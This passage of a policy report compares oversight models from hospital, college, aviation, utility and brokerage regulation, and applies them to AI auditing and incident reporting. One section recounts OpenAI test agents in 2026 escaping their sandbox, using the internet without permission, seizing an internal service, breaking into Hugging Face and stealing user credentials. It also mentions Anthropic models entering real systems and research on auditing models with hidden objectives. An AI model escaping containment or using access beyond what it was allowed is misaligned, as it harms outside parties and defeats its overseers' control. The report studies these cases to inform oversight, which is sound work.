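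The commission's president called the findings misleading and told American Medical News (2004) that the hospitals had met 98 percent of Medicare's requirements. The figure was correct, since inspectors had checked about 22 conditions at each of 500 hospitals, or 11,000 in all, and found 241 failures. But it measures how well the hospitals complied, not how well their inspectors detected failures, because an inspector who passed every hospital without visiting would also have been right about 98 percent of the conditions.

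### The disparity rate

CMS sums up these comparisons in a disparity rate, the share of all follow-up inspections in which state inspectors found a serious deficiency and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable. If state inspectors visit 200 hospitals and find serious deficiencies at 50, and the accreditor had caught the problems at only 15 of those, its disparity rate is 35 divided by 200, or about 18 percent. Under the rules GAO examined, CMS reviewed an accreditor's approval when its rate reached 20 percent, a threshold officials had picked by guessing what Congress would accept.

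GAO showed how the rate can mislead. If 100 of the 200 hospitals had serious deficiencies and the accreditor caught 30 of them, it would again have caught 30 percent of the deficient hospitals, but its disparity rate would be 35 percent. An accreditor can therefore pass one year and fail another with equally skilled inspectors, because the hospitals have changed. The share of deficient hospitals that the accreditor missed is a better measure of its inspectors, and can be calculated from the same data.

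| | State follow-up inspections | Hospitals with serious deficiencies | Missed by the accreditor | Disparity rate | Share of deficient hospitals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002, Joint Commission only | 500 | 157 | 123 | 25% | 78% |
| 2019, all hospital accreditors | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| October 2019 to March 2020, all hospital accreditors | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |

The later figures, from CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), are the most recent because CMS suspended the follow-up inspections when the pandemic began and did not resume them. The last sample is small, and CMS counts an inspection as a miss even if the accreditor overlooked only one serious deficiency. Even so, the accreditors had clearly not solved the problem that GAO described. The misses also went beyond fire safety. In 2019 the Joint Commission missed serious health and safety problems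 in 31 percent of the follow-up sample and serious building problems in 23 percent.

State inspections are an imperfect standard for judging accreditors. California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of the inspections that GAO studied, Florida and New York in fewer than 10 percent, and Louisiana in none. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states, so some inspectors must have been missing a great deal or judging more harshly than others. The disparity rate doesn't reflect this because it counts only the deficiencies that the state found and the accreditor missed. An accreditor gets no credit for finding a problem that the state overlooked or that the hospital fixed before the state arrived.

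CMS will switch to a different measure in June 2027, when its rule *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) takes effect. Government inspectors will accompany the accreditor's team instead of inspecting the hospital again. They will calculate a "process disparity rate", the share of the Medicare conditions the team should have examined that it didn't. A team that examines 75 of 100 such conditions has a rate of 25 percent. The American Hospital Association says the change is meant to reduce the burden on hospitals.

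In a pilot from 2018 to 2019, the new rate averaged 10 percent over 11 hospital inspections, compared with 42 percent on the old measure in 2019. The drop doesn't show that inspections improved, because the old rate measured whether inspectors found problems, while the new one measures whether they looked, and an inspector can check every condition and still miss a problem. People also work harder when someone is watching, as GAO had found when federal officials accompanied state inspectors to nursing homes.

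The same rule deals with conflicts of interest that CMS had tolerated for years. Some accreditors sold consulting to hospitals they accredited, including mock inspections before the real one. The Joint Commission has had a consulting affiliate since 1986, according to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006). CMS (2026) told state inspectors in a memo that some accreditors let facilities choose dates when they would not be inspected, and that some facilities stayed accredited after Medicare had expelled them. The rule restricts such consulting and requires accreditors to drop any facility that Medicare expels.

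Until 2020, CMS scored accreditors on things like whether they sent letters on time and kept a database current. Accreditors did so well that CMS retired the measures, and it later acknowledged that the measures had not assessed the inspections themselves.

### Whether patients do better

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. Among Medicare patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days of admission to an accredited hospital and 10.6 percent after admission to a state-inspected one. The difference did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Death rates for six types of surgery were the same. Accredited hospitals had slightly lower readmission rates for medical patients, while state-inspected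 hospitals got slightly better ratings from patients. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other accreditors.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve, and cited a count in which only 2 percent of studies were negative and 13 percent neutral. The column appeared in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, which helps choose the Joint Commission's board. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of research from several countries, lists 15 studies that found better patient outcomes and five that found no effect. But some of these studies compared hospitals that followed accreditation standards closely with hospitals that did not, and well-run hospitals may both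 follow standards and save more patients.

Lam and colleagues' result is fairly good news for delegation, because patients did about as well in hospitals with private inspectors as in those the state inspected. Every hospital in the study had some inspector, so the study cannot show whether inspection helps, but it gives some reason to doubt that it does. If accreditors miss most of the hospitals where the state finds serious problems, and death rates barely differ, then the deficiencies inspectors look for may have little to do with whether patients die.

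### A college accreditor that lost recognition twice

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) mostly accredited for-profit colleges, whose executives held many of its board seats. Its approval opened federal student aid to many campuses of Corinthian Colleges and to ITT Technical Institute, two large chains. Corinthian collapsed in 2015 and ITT in 2016, after government lawsuits accused both of deceptive or predatory conduct. ACICS kept Corinthian's campuses accredited until the company collapsed, and it did not threaten ITT's accreditation until April 2016. The federal government later canceled $5.8 billion in loans to Corinthian's former students and $3.9 billion to ITT's.

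The Education Department withdrew its recognition of ACICS in December 2016. In March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the education secretary had failed to consider evidence that ACICS had submitted, and sent the case back. The next secretary, Betsy DeVos, restored recognition, although the department's career staff had found that ACICS fell short on 57 of 93 federal criteria. In 2020 reporters from *USA Today* visited Reagan National University in South Dakota, which ACICS had accredited, and found no sign of students or teachers. The department withdrew recognition again in 2021 and rejected ACICS's final appeal in August 2022, more than seven years after Corinthian closed.

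Competition among accreditors was part of the trouble. For-profit colleges could choose among several, and ACICS depended on their fees, so it could lose a chain with dozens of campuses if it was strict. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a similar incentive, but a college accreditor also writes the standards, so it can attract clients by requiring less of them as well as by checking less. Competition did help when ACICS first lost recognition, because its colleges could apply to other accreditors. The department therefore did not have to choose between keeping a bad accreditor and cutting off federal aid to every student at nearly 250 colleges.

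The severity of the penalty was also a problem, since closing a college hurts the students the accreditor is supposed to protect. In 2014 GAO reported that accreditors had terminated the accreditation of about 1 percent of colleges over four and a half years, and that they were no more likely to terminate accreditation or impose probation when a college had weak student outcomes than when it had strong ones. The department faced the same problem in disciplining accreditors, since dropping one endangers every college it accredits.

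Hospital accreditors also seldom deny accreditation, their harshest penalty. The Joint Commission did so four times in fiscal 2021, when it reported 913 hospital inspections. But when state inspectors find a serious deficiency at an accredited hospital, CMS suspends the hospital's deemed status and puts it under state supervision until it fixes the problem. The hospital can keep treating Medicare patients during that time. AI auditors could face similar intermediate penalties before disqualification, such as losing the right to take new clients or having to work alongside a second auditor.

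### Recognition as a political tool

The Education Department's power over accreditors has become more political. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Donald Trump called accreditation his "secret weapon" against colleges he considered too left-wing. In an April 2025 executive order, he told the department to deny or withdraw recognition from accreditors whose diversity requirements it judged unlawful, recognize new accreditors, and make it easier for colleges to switch. That June, the department notified Columbia University's accreditor that Columbia had violated antidiscrimination law and no longer appeared to meet the accreditor's standards. The accreditor issued a warning to Columbia within weeks. Harvard's accreditor received a similar notice in July.

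Accreditors require colleges to obey the law, so the notices had a legal basis. But officials who control recognition can use it to influence standards and decisions that the law leaves to accreditors. Six southern public university systems also announced plans in 2025 to create their own accreditor. It could bring new ideas or be more lenient with the universities that founded it.

AI auditors would face similar pressure. An agency that could disqualify an auditor at will might punish it for a finding that embarrassed the administration or a favored company. Requiring published grounds, a hearing and court review would reduce that danger but also slow the removal of bad auditors. For example, the court ruling that protected ACICS from a careless decision also helped keep it in business for four more years.

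### Who could disqualify an AI auditor

SAFA's reported plan covers the qualifications of both audit firms and individual auditors, according to 李. An industry body could do parts of this well, such as testing technical skill and setting rules for handling secret files, but it is less suited to removing auditors. SAFA would presumably make those decisions itself, and no grounds for removal or process for outside appeal were publicly known by early December. An auditor that found serious faults at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would depend for its credentials on a body those companies had founded. Lenient auditors would also face little risk of penalty unless SAFA chose to check their work.

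California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and developers. Later bills call such bodies independent verification organizations. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

The attorney general could revoke a body's approval if its plan was misleading, it systematically failed to follow the plan, it lost its independence from the industry, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had certified caused significant harm. These are sensible grounds, and all but the last would let the state act before a disaster. But someone in the attorney general's office would have to examine and understand the verifiers' work. Because a lenient certificate would give a developer the same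 legal protection as a strict one, verifiers would also be tempted to compete on leniency, as ACICS did. SB 813 did not pass in 2025, but legislators elsewhere, including in Ohio and Virginia, have considered similar bills.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and government would revoke a regulator's license if its clients missed the targets. Hadfield and Clark expected competition to improve oversight instead of weakening it, because companies could not opt out and government would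 judge regulators by results.

The proposal suits harms that happen often enough to be counted, but it works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a developer causes a disaster, and a private regulator lets each of its three clients run a risk of 1 in 100, ten times the limit. There is still about a 74 percent chance that none of them has a disaster in ten years, which would leave the regulator with a perfect record.

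Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modeled regulatory markets in *Both Eyes Open* and found that paying private regulators only for catching unsafe behavior can also backfire. Companies learn how closely they are watched and adjust, which leaves the regulators with less reason to develop better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when government finds that they missed something they should have caught. That again requires a government able to find what the regulators missed.

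*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from that requirement. It says there is no healthy market of verifiers yet, so government examiners would do all the work at first. Private verifiers could join later, one risk area at a time, and only government could accredit them or withdraw accreditation. In the final stage, two verifiers would examine each developer in each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by government. Government would also keep doing some examinations itself. A marked difference between two results would prompt a review. Unlike the disparity rate, the review would treat both sets of findings as open to question. But such a difference would put a verifier's accreditation at risk only if the review found bad faith, so a verifier that was honest but incompetent would not lose its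 accreditation over it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more hopeful about competition. Under its proposal, specialized private evaluators would answer to the agencies that already know each subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. Agencies would compare the evaluators' performance, and evaluators would audit each other. To keep developers from shopping for the easiest evaluator, CAISI would set a minimum standard. That standard helps only if someone checks that evaluators meet it, as with hospital accreditors, whose standards were also supposed to be at least as strict as Medicare's.

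All these plans would be stronger with a way to test auditors on problems whose answers are already known. Federal rules already require medical laboratories to analyze samples whose contents are known only to the outside program that supplies them, and a laboratory that keeps getting a test wrong can lose the right to run it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, training a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenging four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its files or training data, did not.

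A government office could plant flaws of this kind in test models and send the models to every accredited auditor once a year. It would learn which auditors miss problems without waiting for a disaster or needing a developer's permission. But auditors would know they were taking a test, and real dangers may not resemble planted ones. The office would also learn little about how an auditor behaves when a paying client wants a favorable report, so it would still need to repeat some real audits.

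## Reporting incidents

A developer's own staff are usually there when something goes wrong, while auditors visit only occasionally. What staff should report, and to whom, depends on the report's purpose.

"Incident reporting" can mean three things. Confidential reports help an industry learn from mistakes and near misses, and they work best when the people who made the mistakes write them. Urgent notices go to whoever can limit the damage, such as a victim or an emergency agency, and have to arrive before anyone fully understands the event. Public disclosure lets customers, voters and courts hold a company responsible, so it has to name the company.

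A single channel serves these purposes badly. Staff will describe their own errors candidly if they expect secrecy and leniency, but then the public cannot hold anyone responsible for those errors. If every report goes to prosecutors or the press, companies will have lawyers write them, and near misses that no outsider noticed will go unreported. Companies that fear publicity will also delay urgent notices until they are sure of their facts.

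### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning.

The FAA opened a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The airline pilots' union said another organization had to receive the reports and suggested NASA. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted on strong protection from penalties as well. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on those terms in 1976, with NASA running it and the FAA paying for it.

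A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for a name and telephone number. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the pilot with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and remove identifying details from the report. If they see a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert people who can correct it, but NASA can't order anyone to act. NASA adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database and discusses some in a newsletter.

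If the FAA learns of the error in another way, for example from radar, and opens a case, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days and had not committed another violation in the previous five years (NASA, 2021). The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

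The system therefore gives up very little enforcement. The FAA can no longer punish some honest mistakes, but it would never have heard about many of them, and it can still punish recklessness.

According to NASA (2017), the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports by September 2017, including 91,970 in 2016, and had issued over 6,350 alerts. That is about one alert for every 230 reports. Most reports describe familiar problems, so they are useful partly because researchers can find patterns across many of them.

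The number of reports does not measure how safe flying is, because reporting is voluntary, nobody verifies most reports, and pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to file. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, warns against statistical claims based only on how often a problem appears in the reports. Fifty reports about a runway show that it confuses pilots, but not that it is more dangerous than one with five reports.

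An industry body could run a similar system for AI, provided it had no role in punishing the people who reported. But anonymity would be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a few companies could have filed a report about an unreleased model escaping a test, and their competitors might guess which one did. Forgiving a company for an error that endangered the public would also be a bigger concession than forgiving one pilot.

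### Utilities with nothing to report

NERC runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which collects reports of cyber and physical threats from utilities and warns others. Because NERC also penalizes utilities, the center's staff may not pass what they learn to NERC's enforcement staff. This barrier has the same purpose as having NASA collect incident reports in aviation, but it requires utilities to trust one department of NERC to keep secrets from another.

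Some reporting by utilities is mandatory, so it does not depend on trust. They must notify the Department of Energy of the most serious emergencies within an hour, and the department publishes a yearly list of major disturbances. A NERC standard also requires utilities to report certain cyber incidents to the center and to the federal government.

For years the standard covered only incidents that had disrupted work needed to keep the grid reliable. FERC noted in a 2018 order that utilities had reported none in 2015 or 2016. In 2016, a federal response team dealt with 59 cyber incidents in the energy sector, which also includes oil and gas. FERC ordered NERC to cover attempted intrusions too, and the stronger standard took effect in January 2021. Utilities now have one hour to report a compromise and until the end of the next day to report an attempt. The industry had the expertise to run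 the reporting center, but a public supervisor had to make it report near misses.

### Complaints that disappeared

FINRA runs BrokerCheck, a free public database where investors can look up a broker's employment history, customer complaints and disciplinary record. Firms must report this information, and state regulators and future employers use it too.

Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase, or "expunge", a complaint. FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022) explains that arbitrators must first find that the allegation was factually impossible, clearly erroneous or false, or that the broker was not involved. When the SEC approved these grounds, it expected erasure to be an extraordinary remedy.

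*Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016 to erase misconduct allegations from brokers' records. The requests covered about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers with past erasures were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct.

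That last comparison doesn't show that erasing records causes misconduct, because brokers with complaints may already have been riskier than average. Honigsberg and Jacob therefore used the random assignment of arbitrators, some of whom were more lenient than others, and found that brokers who won erasure were more likely to reoffend than those who were refused. Erasure also improved brokers' long-term careers, which gave them a reason to keep requesting it. Arbitrators granted 59 erasures in 2015 and 545 in 2018, according to figures from an association of investors' lawyers in Welsch (2021), *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records. Why That’s a Problem*.

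The hearings were often one-sided because customers who had already settled with a firm had little reason to return to defend their complaints, so arbitrators could end up hearing only from the broker. In 2023 the SEC approved FINRA rules that require three specially trained arbitrators to agree unanimously in many of these cases and that let state regulators take part. An industry body can run a public register well, but someone has to argue for keeping information that its members want removed.

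### What AI developers must report

California and the European Union legally require developers to report AI incidents, and New York and Illinois soon will. The state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU rules apply to developers of models the EU classifies as posing systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
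|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
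| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Legal duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* starts the reporting period when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar trigger in Illinois. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The New York wording makes it harder for a company to delay a report by continuing to investigate.

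The EU code sets deadlines by type of harm. Companies that signed it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then update officials until they have resolved the incident.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" matters more than its deadlines. Three of the four categories in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's files, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, can be reportable without injury or damage, but only if the deception shows a materially increased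 catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Before passing the bill, California legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). That change reduces trivial reports but also leaves out most near misses, as NERC's old cyber standard did. New York and Illinois use much the same definitions.

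FERC could order NERC to widen its standard, but no California agency can widen SB 53's definition without new legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that any federal law should let an agency change which incidents companies must report. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake fairly quickly, while Congress can take years even when its members agree a law needs changing.

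The public will see little of what companies file. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's reports are exempt from public records requests and that officials may redact trade secrets even in copies for legislators. The state must publish anonymized totals every year from January 2027, and New York must do so from January 2028. The State of California's official register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first due date but no filed report. No count of incident reports was public by early December 2026.

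### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models when AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack another company. They were looking for information that might help them pass the test.

OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. It writes in its technical report that in May an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the responders on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service, so they took the service offline and added new restrictions. Testing resumed two days later.

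Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, and it found stolen credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. The two companies compared evidence on July 20 and realized they were probably looking at the same attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

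OpenAI had known about related behavior since May, and Hugging Face knew by July 16 that it had been hacked, so a shared confidential channel might have helped them make the connection sooner. But the channel would have worked only if OpenAI's staff had considered the early warnings worth reporting, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the warnings were at the time.

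A state official told California legislators in August that the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, of the state's emergency services office, said that this incident and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta became known through voluntary disclosure. When a legislator asked whether the state had received any reports through its SB 53 portal, Snow did not give a number.

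The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, contrary to what KQED reported. The larger obstacle was probably the requirement to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to assess. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event better, though it is less clear whether the code covers the research prototype that did most of the damage, since OpenAI did not intend to release it.

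Officials had different views of the gap. A spokesperson for the emergency services office told Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI developer. OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger law, according to the same article.

### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study why the agents behaved as they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26, reports the results and describes the terms of the study.

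The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI limited the period they studied to June 26 through July 13, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

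The arrangement was better than these limits suggest. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. But they also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced judgment calls during drafting and editing.

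State officials were not bound by those terms. California's attorney general opened an investigation and sued OpenAI in November.

### What the other developers learned

The disclosure helped at least one competitor. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search about 140,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. This happened because an outside company running the tests had left internet access open by mistake, not because the models had broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access.

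Developers already had a private way to share such information. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum does not publish what they share, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members send or whether anyone acts on them. Guru's account suggests that Anthropic did not know enough to check its logs until OpenAI went public, about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff first noticed agents using the internet without permission.

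OpenAI told the same hearing that it had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. These lessons are useful, and some might be unsafe to publish. But voluntary disclosure lets the company choose which incidents to report. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

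### What an industry body could have compelled

If SAFA had existed in July, its membership rules could have required OpenAI to report the June alert, which California's law did not cover. An industry body could write such a rule faster than a legislature and keep engineers on call who could understand the report. It could also, without naming OpenAI, warn other members to check their own tests.

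If OpenAI had refused to hand over internal messages or let its staff answer questions, a voluntary body could have expelled it but could not have made it comply. Hugging Face and the other companies whose services the agents used were not among SAFA's founders and would have had no obligations to it. A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) could do more. FINRA, for example, can demand records and testimony from member firms and bar brokers who refuse, but it has no such power over a victim outside the industry.

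According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that developers log incidents of this kind and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. An industry body could handle this as long as developers cooperate.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency separate from the FAA, investigates plane crashes in the United States. It sets the scope of its own investigations and can subpoena records, so it does not have to rely on companies' cooperation. It cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to be guarded. Airlines and manufacturers lend it experts, who work under its direction. A similar board for AI could have borrowed engineers from OpenAI's competitors and examined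 how OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June, which METR and Redwood had to leave out.

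## Enforcing the rules

An accident board can establish what a developer did wrong, but somebody else has to act on the findings. Enforcement ranges from finding violations to ordering remedies, fining or expelling companies, and stopping a product. A private body can do a version of each by contract, because a company that joins can agree in advance to open its records and accept penalties.

| | What a membership contract can provide | What takes legal authority |
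|---|---|---|
| Finding violations | Inspection of records and systems that members have agreed to open | Subpoenas to companies that refuse, and to outsiders such as cloud providers |
| Ordering remedies | Repairs as a condition of staying a member | Orders that bind a company even if it leaves |
| Fining | Fines that members have agreed to pay | Fines on companies that never agreed |
| Expelling | Loss of membership and its benefits | Loss of the right to do business |
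| Stopping a product | A promise to hold back a model that fails a test | A ban on release, whoever made the model |

Private bodies can use contracts to impose severe penalties. In 2007 the FIA, the private governing body of motor sport, fined the McLaren team $100 million for holding a competitor's secret technical documents, a larger fine than FINRA has ever imposed on a firm. McLaren did not appeal, since it could not race in Formula One anywhere else. The FIA's power depended on what McLaren would lose by leaving. Brokers would face a similar loss if they left FINRA, because federal law requires them to be members to deal with the public.

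### FINRA's penalties

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a brokerage firm, and it can bar individuals from working for any member firm. FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the totals for these sanctions.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and surrendered profits, in millions | $60.7 | $97.9 | $64.4 | $103.2 | $75.6 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

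ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions for 2025, 22 percent fewer than it counted for 2024, and $75 million in fines. A single fine of $26 million made up more than a third of the total, according to the compliance company Quest CE. Only ten fines reached $1 million (InvestmentNews, *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, 2026).

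FINRA imposed the $26 million fine on Robinhood, a trading app. It had already fined Robinhood $57 million in 2021, its largest fine ever, for partly different failings. The second fine was less than 1 percent of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations".

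Kahn also reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it applied the label to none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, searched public records and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

FINRA expelled four of its more than 3,200 member firms, which could mean that most brokerages behave well or that FINRA is lenient. Penalty totals would be low in either case, so outsiders' own measurements of misconduct are better evidence.

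### The missing eighths

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Each dealer quoted a price to buy a stock and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference. In the early 1990s dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. If they all avoided the odd eighths, the gap between the best buying and selling prices could never be less than a quarter. An investor who bought and then resold 1,000 shares would lose $250 to a gap of a quarter, compared with $125 to a gap of an eighth.

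In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Odd eighths were almost absent from the quotes for 70 of them, including Apple. Quotes for similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges used the full range of eighths. They tested other explanations, such as differences in trading volume, but none accounted for the pattern. They raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding.

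Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly started quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, and the gaps between their buying and selling prices shrank by nearly half. Dealers' costs could hardly have halved overnight, which strengthened the case that the old gaps had not reflected costs.

The SEC investigated for two years, partly by listening to recordings of traders' telephone calls, and published its report in August 1996. The SEC found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and had harassed those who broke it. The NASD had known of evidence for the convention by 1990 but had not properly investigated. It had also been lax about dealers who refused to honor their quotes or reported trades late. But it had vigorously pursued firms that the dealers disliked, whose customers used an automated system to trade against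 dealers with out-of-date prices. The SEC concluded that dealers had too much influence over the NASD's regulatory work.

Thomas expects members of an AI industry body to favor enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinized. The NASD's record supports part of this. The dealers wanted and got enforcement against firms that cost them money. But when nearly all the powerful members profited from the same violation, none had a reason to complain. The AI equivalent would be a practice that every leading developer finds convenient, such as light monitoring of models used only inside the company.

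The SEC censured the NASD and required it to spend an extra $100 million over five years on policing its market. The NASD had already begun to separate its regulatory arm from the running of Nasdaq. A voluntary body with the same failings would have had no supervisor to make it fix them. Still, the SEC had supervised the NASD for more than half a century without exposing the problem, which two professors uncovered using a database of quotes.

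### Advisers who found new jobs

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), used FINRA's public records to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, which in the study included settled customer complaints as well as findings by regulators and courts. The share was above 15 percent at some of the largest firms. About a third of the advisers with a record had more than one offense, and an adviser with a past offense was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one.

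Employers did punish misconduct. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after it came to light, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, which implies that roughly seven in ten offenders were still advising customers a year later. The firms that hired them tended to already employ more people with misconduct records, so advisers dismissed by stricter firms became concentrated at careless ones.

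A settlement does not prove guilt, and some of these offenses were too minor to justify a lifetime ban, but arbitrators had erased some complaints, so the true rates may be higher. The study does not compare FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, and it was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' histories. It shows that publishing a record and leaving employers to act on it removes few repeat offenders. FINRA could have barred more of them and used its legal powers to enforce the bars across the industry. An AI body without such powers could withdraw a safety manager's credential, but developers could still employ that person in the same role.

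### Madoff and the SEC

The Madoff fraud tests the claim that the state would have done better. Bernard Madoff ran a respected brokerage firm and had been chairman of Nasdaq. In a separate advisory business, he took clients' money, pretended to invest it, and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Clients had lost more than $17 billion of the money they had put in.

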